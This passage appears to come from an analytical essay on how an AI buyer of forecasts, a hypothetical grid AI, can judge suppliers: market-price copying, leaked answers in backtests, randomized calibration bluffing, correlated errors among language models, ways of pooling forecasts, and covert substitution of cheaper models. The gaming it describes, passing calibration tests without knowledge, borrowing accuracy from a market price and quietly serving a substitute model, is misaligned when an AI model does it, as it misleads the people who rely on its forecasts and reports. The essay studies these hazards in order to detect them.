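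The interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. A contest of 99 questions can therefore reliably detect a gap of about five points, but confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. Wilson reports that the bot team scored −0.26 in the summer contest, with a p-value of 0.935. Individual professionals kept more of a lead, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

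The objection Good Judgment published in July cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that people were still far ahead of AI forecasters. The 2026 results no longer support this. The best AI forecasters are now roughly level with very good human ones on short-term public questions. A buyer still needs to know how much of that accuracy was available for free.

### Accuracy borrowed from a market price

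For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench's prompts include the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A forecaster can score well by copying that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, tested 527 entries that had each answered at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. It found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would come out positive by luck.

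The test scores measure each entry against the price on the day the forecast was due, although Dominus describes this result as losing to the price that the forecasters had seen. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older price, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price in their prompts. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than a forecaster that copied the older price, though this count does not account for luck.

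A more direct experiment gave ForecastBench's baseline models the same questions with and without the price. On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The models therefore got nearly all of their apparent skill from the price, and departing from it slightly lowered their score.

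Two entries beat the market significantly before correcting for the other tests. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it topped a leaderboard based on many of the same questions.

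*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) finds a similar result for frontier models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and finds that superforecasters added much more information. The paper is a company's preprint, and its comparison with superforecasters uses one round.

The grid AI should measure skill in the same way, by subtracting the score of the best free forecast on the same days. If a public agency publishes a daily estimate of shortfall risk, a supplier could resell it and achieve a Brier score of 0.1344 without adding anything for a grid AI that reads the agency's website. Comparing scores from different periods can also mislead. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the benchmark's pool of questions had become harder.

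### Leaked answers in backtests

A new supplier may have no live record, but it can offer a backtest, in which its model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. This is fast and cheap, but information about the outcomes can leak into the test. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, name such leaks as one of two main reasons to doubt claims that language models forecast as well as people. The other is that benchmark performance may not carry over to real forecasting.

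Search engines are one way that answers can leak into a test on past questions. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 questions with known outcomes, with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. One search, about North Korean missile tests, returned an article from 2016. A box of related stories beside the article mentioned a launch in December 2023, which settled the question.

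El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions that opened after its training data ended. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, no better than with no pages and close to the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the score improved to 0.108. A buyer who saw only the second score would wrongly conclude that the model was an excellent forecaster.

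The model's training data can also contain the answer. Auditors commonly check for this by comparing scores on events before and after the training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern auditors read as leakage. A model legitimately knows more about events soon after its training ends than about later ones, and auditors can't distinguish this advantage from memorization by looking at scores alone.

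A faint memory of past outcomes is enough to distort an AI system's backtest. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage moves the forecast the system would otherwise have made, h, a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y. The forecast becomes (1 − w)h + wy, and its Brier score becomes (1 − w)²(h − y)². Moving halfway to the outcome cuts this error by 75%. For example, if the system would have given a 20% chance to an event that didn't happen, moving halfway lowers the forecast to 10% and the score from 0.04 to 0.01.

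Auditors can measure leakage if they have an outside reference. One is a second model whose training ended before all of the test events, and which should lose accuracy over time at the same rate. Another is the cutoff date, where legitimate knowledge should fade gradually but memorized answers should stop abruptly. Zhang and Stadie used these methods on five leading models that had looked suspicious on the usual check, and found no significant leakage at the cutoff. A backtest with such a reference deserves some weight. The grid AI can protect its own records more simply, by counting only forecasts that it received and stored before the outcome.

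### New versions and new kinds of question

Even an honest live record covers only the version of the system that was tested, and suppliers keep changing their systems. In the months before the parity announcement, for example, Cassi refined how its system gathers and combines information. Buyers can't assume that such changes are improvements, even though suppliers usually intend them to be. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt and different models or settings. At high reasoning effort, the bot using GPT-5.1 scored 11.32 and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.62. The confidence intervals overlap, so the older model may not be better, but nearly 300 questions were too few to show that the upgrade helped.

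If the grid AI starts a new record at every update, it may never collect enough forecasts to judge any version. Pooling the versions avoids this, but the AI may then credit the current version with its predecessor's skill. A reasonable compromise is to give older versions less weight and to run the old and new versions side by side for a while, since comparing their scores on the same days reveals a difference sooner.

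A forecaster with a good record on one subject may also do worse on another. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked four models from 2025 or earlier to forecast questions on six subjects without searching for news. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.14 on geopolitics and 0.28 on sport, where always answering 50% would have scored better. These figures are rough because each subject had only 25 questions. Giving the models recent news articles improved most of their scores on finance and sport but worsened most of them on entertainment. In one case, a model correctly rated tariffs on China as unlikely to pass 150%, then reversed that forecast when given headlines that called the rise likely.

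A forecaster's average accuracy over many subjects can hide bias in some of them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

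People who receive forecasts often need answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a shortfall is if the grid asks factories to use less power. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

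A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a receiver that wants to know what its action would cause. Grid operators ask factories to cut back on dangerous days, so a forecaster may correctly give a higher chance of a shortfall when operators make that request, even though the requests prevent some shortfalls. Historical records don't show what would have happened if the operators had acted differently. The institute is therefore testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play from there many times.

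Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest bias rather than bad luck. A receiver whose plans depend on AI progress should not rely on a forecaster's good record in elections or economics.

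### Outcomes the receiver never sees

When the grid AI buys reserve, it can still record whether demand would have exceeded supply. Other hedges remove that evidence. Suppose the grid AI instead pays factories to cut demand whenever the forecast is 36%, and this prevents any shortfall. Its log will contain no shortfalls after 36% forecasts, even if every warning was justified. If it concluded that the forecaster was too cautious and stopped hedging, its average cost would rise from $70,000 to $200,000 a day.

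Leaving the hedged days out of the record avoids that mistake but leaves only the 4% forecasts, so the record cannot show whether the 36% warnings were worth acting on. A supplier could issue false alarms on half of all days, and each would cost the grid $100,000 without harming the supplier's record.

One remedy is to skip the hedge on a few days chosen at random. If the grid AI skips one hedge in 20, it can count each skipped day 20 times to estimate what would have happened without any hedges. This is fairly cheap near the break-even probability. Skipping the hedge costs only $20,000 more on average when the chance is 12%, but $260,000 more when it is 36%. No operator should run the experiment when the disaster could kill people. Finding a measurement that the hedge doesn't hide, such as how much power the factories would have used, is usually better.

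A forecaster's record also stops growing when the receiver stops asking for forecasts. Even the calibrated forecaster gives a 4% forecast before a shortfall about once in 50 days, so it has about a 45% chance of at least one such miss in a 30-day month. A grid AI that dropped suppliers after their first miss would lose nearly half of the good ones within a month and never discover the mistake. It can avoid this by continuing to buy and score a supplier's forecasts without acting on them.

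Suppliers can also create gaps by answering only easy questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score rather than their average, partly to reward answering more questions. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of questions and fills in the missing forecasts at 50%. The grid AI could likewise be required to give a forecast every day, or each missing forecast could be scored as if the supplier had stated the base rate.

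### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass a calibration test while knowing nothing about the events, even when the data are complete and the record is long. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Their method uses only past forecasts and outcomes, chooses each new forecast partly at random, and in the long run gets as close to perfect calibration as desired. It works on any sequence of events, even one picked by an opponent who knows the method but not the next random choice. The randomness is necessary because an opponent who could predict each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise.

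Foster gave a simple version of the method in *A Proof of Calibration via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999). The forecaster tracks how often events have followed each probability it might state, such as 0%, 10% or 20%. Events can't happen less than 0% of the time or more than 100%, so unless some number is already exactly right, there must be two neighbouring numbers where events have been too common after the lower one and too rare after the higher one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random. If the event then happens, the error grows if the forecaster picked the lower number and shrinks if it picked the higher one. If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With the right odds of picking each number, these effects roughly cancel on average, so the errors become small relative to the length of the record.

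Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) extends the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always passes someone who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature generated the outcomes, it could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, then implies that a single randomized strategy passes with the same high probability however nature generates the outcomes.

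Some tests resist manipulation. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) that such a test must use predictions conditional on data that nobody has yet observed, such as what the forecaster would predict for Friday if Thursday brought a shortfall. A receiver that gets only one number a day can't run such a test. An AI forecaster could easily answer many of these questions, but only if the supplier allowed them.

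Comparing forecasters is a more practical solution. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), consider two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. A simple test that favours the forecaster who gave the actual outcomes a higher probability can identify the informed one in a limited time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), group the days by what the other forecasters predicted and check whether each forecaster is still calibrated within each group. An ignorant forecaster that is calibrated overall will usually fail this test if an informed one is also being tested. Neither result helps much if every available forecaster is ignorant.

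The other reply is that bluffing may take too much computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra's *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009) presents a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could reliably pass only by solving problems thought to be intractable. This shows that some tests are hard to cheat in practice, but there are fast ways to cheat ordinary calibration tests.

A calibrated bluffer is less dangerous to the grid AI than it sounds. If shortfalls have followed each stated probability at the stated rate, the grid AI went without reserve only when the true frequency was below 10%. Apart from the forecaster's wasted fee, acting on the forecasts therefore can't have cost more on average than buying reserve every day. But this guarantee covers only the long-run average, and a bluffer has no information about whether tomorrow is dangerous. Comparing the forecaster's Brier score with that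 of the best free forecast would usually expose a bluffer, since it would show little or no resolution beyond that of the free forecast.

### Checking forecasts that have no outcomes yet

Some forecasts won't resolve for years, and a forecast about tomorrow won't resolve before the grid AI has to act. The AI can still check whether related probabilities are consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must those of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. An event also can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it.

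Suppose the forecaster gives a 4% chance of any shortfall tomorrow and, in a separate conversation, a 7% chance of a shortfall above 500 megawatts. They can't both be right, because the first probability includes the second, and at least one must be off by 1.5 percentage points or more. The grid AI learns this without waiting for an outcome or seeing the forecaster's reasoning.

Current forecasters often fail such checks. Yuan and colleagues tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 that could search for news. Its probabilities for each pair of opposite events should have added up to 100%, but the mean squared error was 0.047, which suggests that a typical pair was off by about 22 percentage points. This is partly because the system answers each question separately.

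It is easy to make forecasts coherent, but doing so doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. When Yuan and colleagues moved the forecasts to the nearest coherent set, they removed all of the coherence violations but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without special training, also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse. For their own method, they trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts using the forecaster's written reasoning, which improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the score fell to 2.7%, so a receiver that gets only numbers should expect a smaller gain in accuracy from this method.

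A forecaster can also be coherent but wrong. One that relies on an outdated list of power stations might give 4% for a shortfall, 96% for no shortfall and 2% for a large one. A dishonest forecaster can also give numbers that add up. The check works best when the grid AI asks the questions separately, so that the forecaster can't adjust its answers to match. Failing the check is a good reason to lower t, but passing it should raise t only slightly.

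## Reading agreement and disagreement among several forecasters

Scores and consistency checks test one forecaster at a time. The grid AI could also ask other suppliers for tomorrow's forecast and compare their answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer paid $8 for a forecast from an AI system called FutureSearch on whether a new initiative would halve the frequency of colds within 14 years. It gave 7% and cited 212 sources. The outcome was years away, so the writer asked a rival system from the company Preseen, which gave 8.8%. This agreement is less reassuring the more likely the two systems are to be wrong together.

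### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Suppose N forecasts each miss the correct probability by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 every forecaster makes the same error. The variance of the average error combines N variances with N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

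Independent forecasts would give σ² / N. The group is therefore worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent forecasters, which is its effective number. Ten forecasters with r = 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r. Even a thousand forecasters with r = 0.5 are worth slightly less than two. The formula also leaves out bias. If every forecaster understates the risk by five percentage points, so does the average.

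In the grid example, the calibrated forecaster's 4% was six times as likely before a safe day as before a shortfall, so it cut the odds of a shortfall from 1:4 to 1:24. If nine more forecasters of the same quality also give 4% and their errors are independent, each forecast divides the odds by six again. The chance of a shortfall drops to about one in 240 million, which is too low to be believable for a power grid.

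A simple correction is to divide the original odds by six once for each effective forecaster. With r = 0.5, the ten forecasts reduce the risk to about 1%. With r = 0.9, they count as only 1.1 effective forecasters and the risk is 3.4%, close to the 4% after one forecast. The correction is exact if the forecasts, converted to log odds, follow bell curves with correlation r among days with the same outcome, and approximate otherwise.

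A single fault could also affect every supplier. The last column of the table assumes a 5% chance that all the suppliers use the same faulty list of power stations and forecast 4% whatever the true risk, and that their errors are otherwise independent.

| Forecasters giving 4% | Risk if errors are independent | Risk if r = 0.5 | Risk with a 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 5.5% |
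| 2 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.0005% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 240 million | 1.0% | 18.3% |

In the last column, the second forecast lowers the risk, but later ones raise it, and the sixth takes it above the break-even probability. Ten independent forecasters would all give 4% on only 0.6% of safe days, so when all ten do, a shared fault is the more likely explanation. Real suppliers also agree for good reasons, such as having read the same accurate weather report, so unanimity is usually less suspicious than in this example. But even a small chance of a shared fault limits how much agreement can lower the risk.

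A second forecast is most useful when the grid AI doubts the first forecaster in particular. In the earlier example, the grid AI was 75% sure that its forecaster worked, a broken one would always give 4%, and the risk after a 4% forecast was 10.4%. If a second supplier's forecaster is equally likely to be broken, but for unrelated reasons, a matching 4% lowers the risk to 5.1%, and the grid AI can go without reserve. The second forecast is worth up to about $32,000 before the grid AI sees it, but it is worth nothing if the second supplier resells the first one's model.

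To estimate r from past forecasts, the grid AI should calculate the correlation separately for shortfall days and safe days. If it pooled all the days, the outcomes themselves would make the errors correlated, because a shortfall makes every low forecast look wrong at once. Even two excellent forecasters would then seem to share most of their errors.

### Evidence that AI models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Part of this agreement may come from the questions,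 since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause makes little difference to a receiver, because a tempting mistake can also fool all of the receiver's forecasters.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after adjusting for company and architecture. This is a problem for a receiver that consults several of the best models, because the mistakes they still make are more likely to coincide.

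In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the effective-number formula to language models that judged which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Using models from different companies did little to help, since the leading models shared about as many errors across companies as three Gemini models shared with one another.

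Estimation tasks give an even lower effective number. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions asking for a rough numerical guess. The average of thirty answers from one model had a median error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer. If the answers had been unbiased and independent on each question, averaging would have cut the error by 74–79%. Averaging did cancel out the random part of the error, but most of the error was the model's typical mistake on that question, which every answer repeated.

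| Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small models as judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Thirty estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Thirty estimates, each from a different model | 0.59 | 1.7 |

These figures come from tasks other than forecasting, and Fortuna and Bertalanič's models were much smaller than the best models of 2026, so the grid AI should not take its value of r from these figures. But they do show that r = 0 is a poor default and that asking the same forecaster thirty times is a very weak check.

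A group can also do worse than its best member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models make the same mistakes.

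That conclusion is too strong. The models averaged about 75%, so a receiver that didn't know which one was best would have gained almost ten percentage points by following the vote. The weak models were also part of the problem, since their votes counted as much as those of the strong ones. Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

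An average correlation can hide the most important failures. Hossain and colleagues found that when mistakes cluster in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. In the grid's case, three suppliers might disagree about most days but all fail in a cold spell because they use the same temperature feed. Their shared failure would barely change a correlation calculated over the whole year.

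### Hard questions and unreliable forecasters

Forecasters may disagree because they are unreliable or because the question is hard, in which case any method would do badly. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) separated these explanations using 928 forecasts of price changes over a quarter for 232 assets, mostly shares. Seven AI advisors made each forecast, all running on Gemini models but with different instructions for analysing an investment.

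When the advisors agreed, the asset was easier to forecast, but their average forecast was not clearly better than a forecast of no price change. In the quarter of cases where they agreed most, their average forecast missed by 10.3 percentage points and the no-change forecast missed by 9.9. In the quarter where they agreed least, the misses were 21.1 and 21.2 points. Most of their disagreement was about volatile assets, whose prices are hard for anyone to predict.

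An asset's past volatility, which anyone can look up, was also a better guide to forecast error than agreement was. The least volatile quarter of cases had an average error of 8.0 points, against 10.3 for the quarter with the most agreement. This advantage almost disappeared when Ramdowar left out one of the four batches of forecasts. The advisors also predicted small changes in most cases, so their errors could not differ much from those of a no-change forecast. The study therefore can't rule out that agreement is somewhat informative.

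Even for predicting direction, agreement seemed to help only when Ramdowar averaged the advisors' answers. When at least six of the seven advisors agreed on the direction, their average had the right sign 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. Using the most common direction instead of the average raised the 44% to 54%.

The grid AI can run the same test on its own records. Suppose the combined forecast has a Brier score of 0.08 on days when the suppliers agree and 0.18 on days when they disagree. If a free public forecast scores 0.10 and 0.20 on those days, the combined forecast is better by 0.02 in both cases, and the days with disagreement are simply harder to forecast. If the free forecast scores 0.10 and 0.16, it beats the combined forecast on days when the suppliers disagree, and the grid AI should use it on those days.

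### When disagreement should trigger a hedge or a check

With costs like the grid's, whether to hedge depends on the combined probability, not on the spread of the forecasts. If that probability is above 10%, the grid AI should buy reserve, even if most of the forecasts are lower. The spread matters for deciding whether to pay for a check.

Suppose two equally credible forecasters give 2% and 16%. The average is 9%, so the grid AI would go without reserve, at an average cost of $90,000. A check that shows which forecaster is right would let it buy reserve only if the 16% forecast is right, which would lower the average cost to $60,000, so the check is worth up to $30,000. A check is worth paying for only if it could change the decision, so disagreement justifies one when the forecasts fall on both sides of the break-even probability.

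A lone warning deserves more attention than a simple average gives it. Suppose nine forecasters give 4% and a tenth gives 60%. The average is 9.6%, just low enough for the grid AI to go without reserve. But if the nine have an error correlation of 0.9 with one another and the tenth is independent, the nine count as only 1.1 independent forecasters. Giving them a combined weight of 1.1 and the tenth a weight of 1 raises the average to 31%, so the grid AI should buy the reserve. With these forecasts, it should buy if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the dissenter is right and the others are wrong. It should also ask for the dissenter's evidence, which may be quick to check, such as a notice that a power station is closing.

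Agreement on a low number doesn't remove the need for a check in the same way. If the suppliers share an error, the grid AI can't detect it from their forecasts, so it has to look for shared data, shared models or a common owner.

### Ways to combine the forecasts

The choice of pooling method can decide whether the grid AI buys the reserve. Suppose five suppliers give 2%, 4%, 4%, 10% and 40%.

| Method | Combined forecast | Decision |
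|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12% | Buy reserve |
| Median | 4% | No reserve |
| Mean of log odds | 7.1% | No reserve |
| Mean of log odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 2.1% | No reserve |

The median is the middle forecast. It protects the grid AI against one supplier that misreads the question, because the median would be 4% whether the highest forecast were 40% or 99%. For the same reason, a correct warning has no more effect on the median when it comes from the only supplier that knows that a power station has closed.

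The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Averaging the forecasts' log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives forecasts near 0% or 100% more influence than they have in a simple mean. If the 2% forecaster changed its answer to 0.01%, the mean would only fall from 12% to 11.6%, but the log-odds result would fall from 7.1% to 2.6%. A single forecast of 0% would bring the log-odds result to zero. That extra influence is reasonable when extreme forecasts reflect strong evidence, but dangerous when they reflect overconfidence.

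Extremizing pushes the combined forecast further from 50%, for example by multiplying its log odds by 1.5. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, trace the method to two observations. Individual forecasters often state probabilities too close to 50%, and each may hold only part of the evidence, so the combined forecast should be more confident than the individual ones. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, finds that language models' probabilities are also too close to 50%. The system corrects for this with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one constant and adds another, and is the same as extremizing when the added constant is zero.

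For rare events, pushing away from 50% can move the forecast the wrong way. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both give 30%, when the base rate is 20%. Each has found a reason to worry, so the combined risk should be above 30%. Doubling the log odds lowers it to 15.5%. The grid AI should measure the adjustment from the base rate instead:

combined log odds = base-rate log odds + k × (average log odds of the forecasts − base-rate log odds).

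With k = 2, two independent forecasts of 30% now combine to 42%. With k = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean of log odds. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the right k for calibrated forecasters is their effective number. If they are overconfident, k should be lower and may need to be below 1.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) compared pooling methods on 94 questions that resolved after all 15 models had finished training. The models could not search for news. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313, the median scored 0.343, and the mean of log odds did worse than both. All three were worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored, so the models were badly overconfident and extremizing would have worsened the scores.

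Douven also fitted a logistic regression to earlier questions to learn how much weight each model should get. It scored 0.241 on the new questions. The regression gave weight mainly to models whose errors differed from the others', and the weights had almost no relation to each model's accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

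This is weaker support for learned weights than it appears, because a score of 0.241 is hardly better than answering 50% every time. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243, and that formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the forecasts less extreme. The grid AI should fit one correction for overconfidence before learning fifteen separate weights from a few hundred days of data.

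No method of combining forecasts is best for every group of forecasters. A plain mean is a sensible start when the grid AI has little data, and a median is safer if the AI expects an occasional nonsensical forecast. The AI should move the combined forecast further from the base rate only if past combined forecasts have been too close to it.

### Choosing members for skill and diversity

A larger group of forecasters can do much worse than a smaller one. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's contests in summer 2026, the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question against professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

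Both skill and diversity matter because the squared error of the mean forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give a shortfall probabilities of 4% and 36%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0016 and 0.1296, which average 0.0656. The variance is 0.0256, so the mean forecast of 20% scores 0.04. Adding a poor forecaster usually increases the variance, but it can increase the average error by more, which makes the mean forecast less accurate.

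Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested this on 113 Metaculus questions. They tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts per question among five models. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar.

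The rules allowed at most three forecasts from any one model, so a single-model team could not have won. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score. Still, the ranking fits the theory, and a supplier that ranks third on a leaderboard may be the one most worth adding.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes a way to choose models for a group when their errors overlap. The method adds one model at a time, picking whichever provides the most new information given those already chosen. The paper also finds that adding models can improve results only up to a limit, because some questions are difficult for all of them.

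Two well-matched forecasters can together do as well as a stronger one. Peng and colleagues combined pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench, using weights learned on separate questions and leaving out the strongest forecaster in each of 16 comparison groups. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster, and adding more forecasters didn't reliably help. Each group had about 70 pairs, though, and finding one good pair after the fact is easier than picking it in advance.

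More independence doesn't guarantee a better answer. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 2.0 to 3.1, and the mixed group's majority vote was the most accurate. On the other dataset, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%.

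The grid AI can start with the supplier that has the best record and keep adding whichever one most improves the combined Brier score. It should stop when the improvement is no longer worth the fee, then confirm the result on days it didn't use for the selection. It can continue adjusting the weights as new outcomes arrive.

### Shared sources and false corroboration

Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same news. Suppose a power company mistakenly announces that a station will reopen tomorrow, a news agency repeats the announcement, and forty websites copy it. If one forecaster cites three of the websites and another cites five different ones, their explanations seem to rest on separate evidence, although both depend on the same announcement.

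The number of sources a forecaster cites is a poor measure of its evidence, because the sources may share errors. If the errors in FutureSearch's 212 sources had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the sources would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Similarly, forecasters that copy the same market price will agree with one another whether or not the price is right.

Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that misleading coverage in a shared news supply can also make AI forecasts less accurate. The grid AI should therefore ask suppliers where each important fact came from and count reports with the same origin only once. It can confirm the most important facts directly, for example by asking the power station whether it will be running.

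### Making forecasts more independent

The most direct way to make forecasters more independent is to give them different evidence. One could receive only the weather data and another only the list of available power stations. Suppose they give 8% and 10%. A simple average is 9%, but each forecaster has separate evidence that tomorrow is safer than the 20% base rate. If the two kinds of evidence are unrelated among days with the same outcome, the formula with k = 2 gives 3.7%. But cold weather both raises demand and causes breakdowns at power stations, so the two are related and the answer should be somewhat higher. Each forecaster also has less information than it would with all of the data, so the grid AI should test whether the split improves the combined forecast's score.

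Varying the kind of model may help too. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small ones, whereas retraining the same small model with a different random seed added almost no independence. A statistical model of electricity demand might differ more from a language model than a second language model would, but the grid AI would have to measure this on its own records.

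Forecasters should also answer before they see one another's forecasts. Fortuna and Bertalanič let small models read their teammates' estimates and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within teams had shrunk by 93%, but the error the models shared on each question had barely changed. Models that revised their answers without seeing their teammates' estimates improved at least as much. A receiver that saw only the final round would have mistaken the models' conformity for strong evidence.

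Discussion can still help when one forecaster knows something that the others don't. The grid AI can collect private forecasts first, then share the forecasters' evidence without their numbers and ask for new forecasts. It should keep both sets. If several suppliers move to 30% after learning that a power station has closed, their new agreement rests on a single fact, which the grid AI can check before it buys the reserve.

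## Checking that the promised computation was run

A supplier's track record is a poor guide to tomorrow's forecast if the supplier has since moved the service to a cheaper model.

Checking which model ran can be valuable even when substitution is unlikely. When the grid AI was 95% sure that the forecaster was informative, a check on this was worth $5,000. By the same calculation, a check for substitution is worth $1,000 if there is a 1% chance that a model with no skill produced the 4% forecast for tomorrow. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible and commercially useful.

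### Evidence of substitution

Suppliers have a reason to swap in a smaller model, since it costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines model substitution as covertly serving a different model from the advertised one. The substitute may be a quantized version, which stores the same weights with fewer bits. Suppliers can also have innocent motives, such as rerouting some requests when a service is busy.

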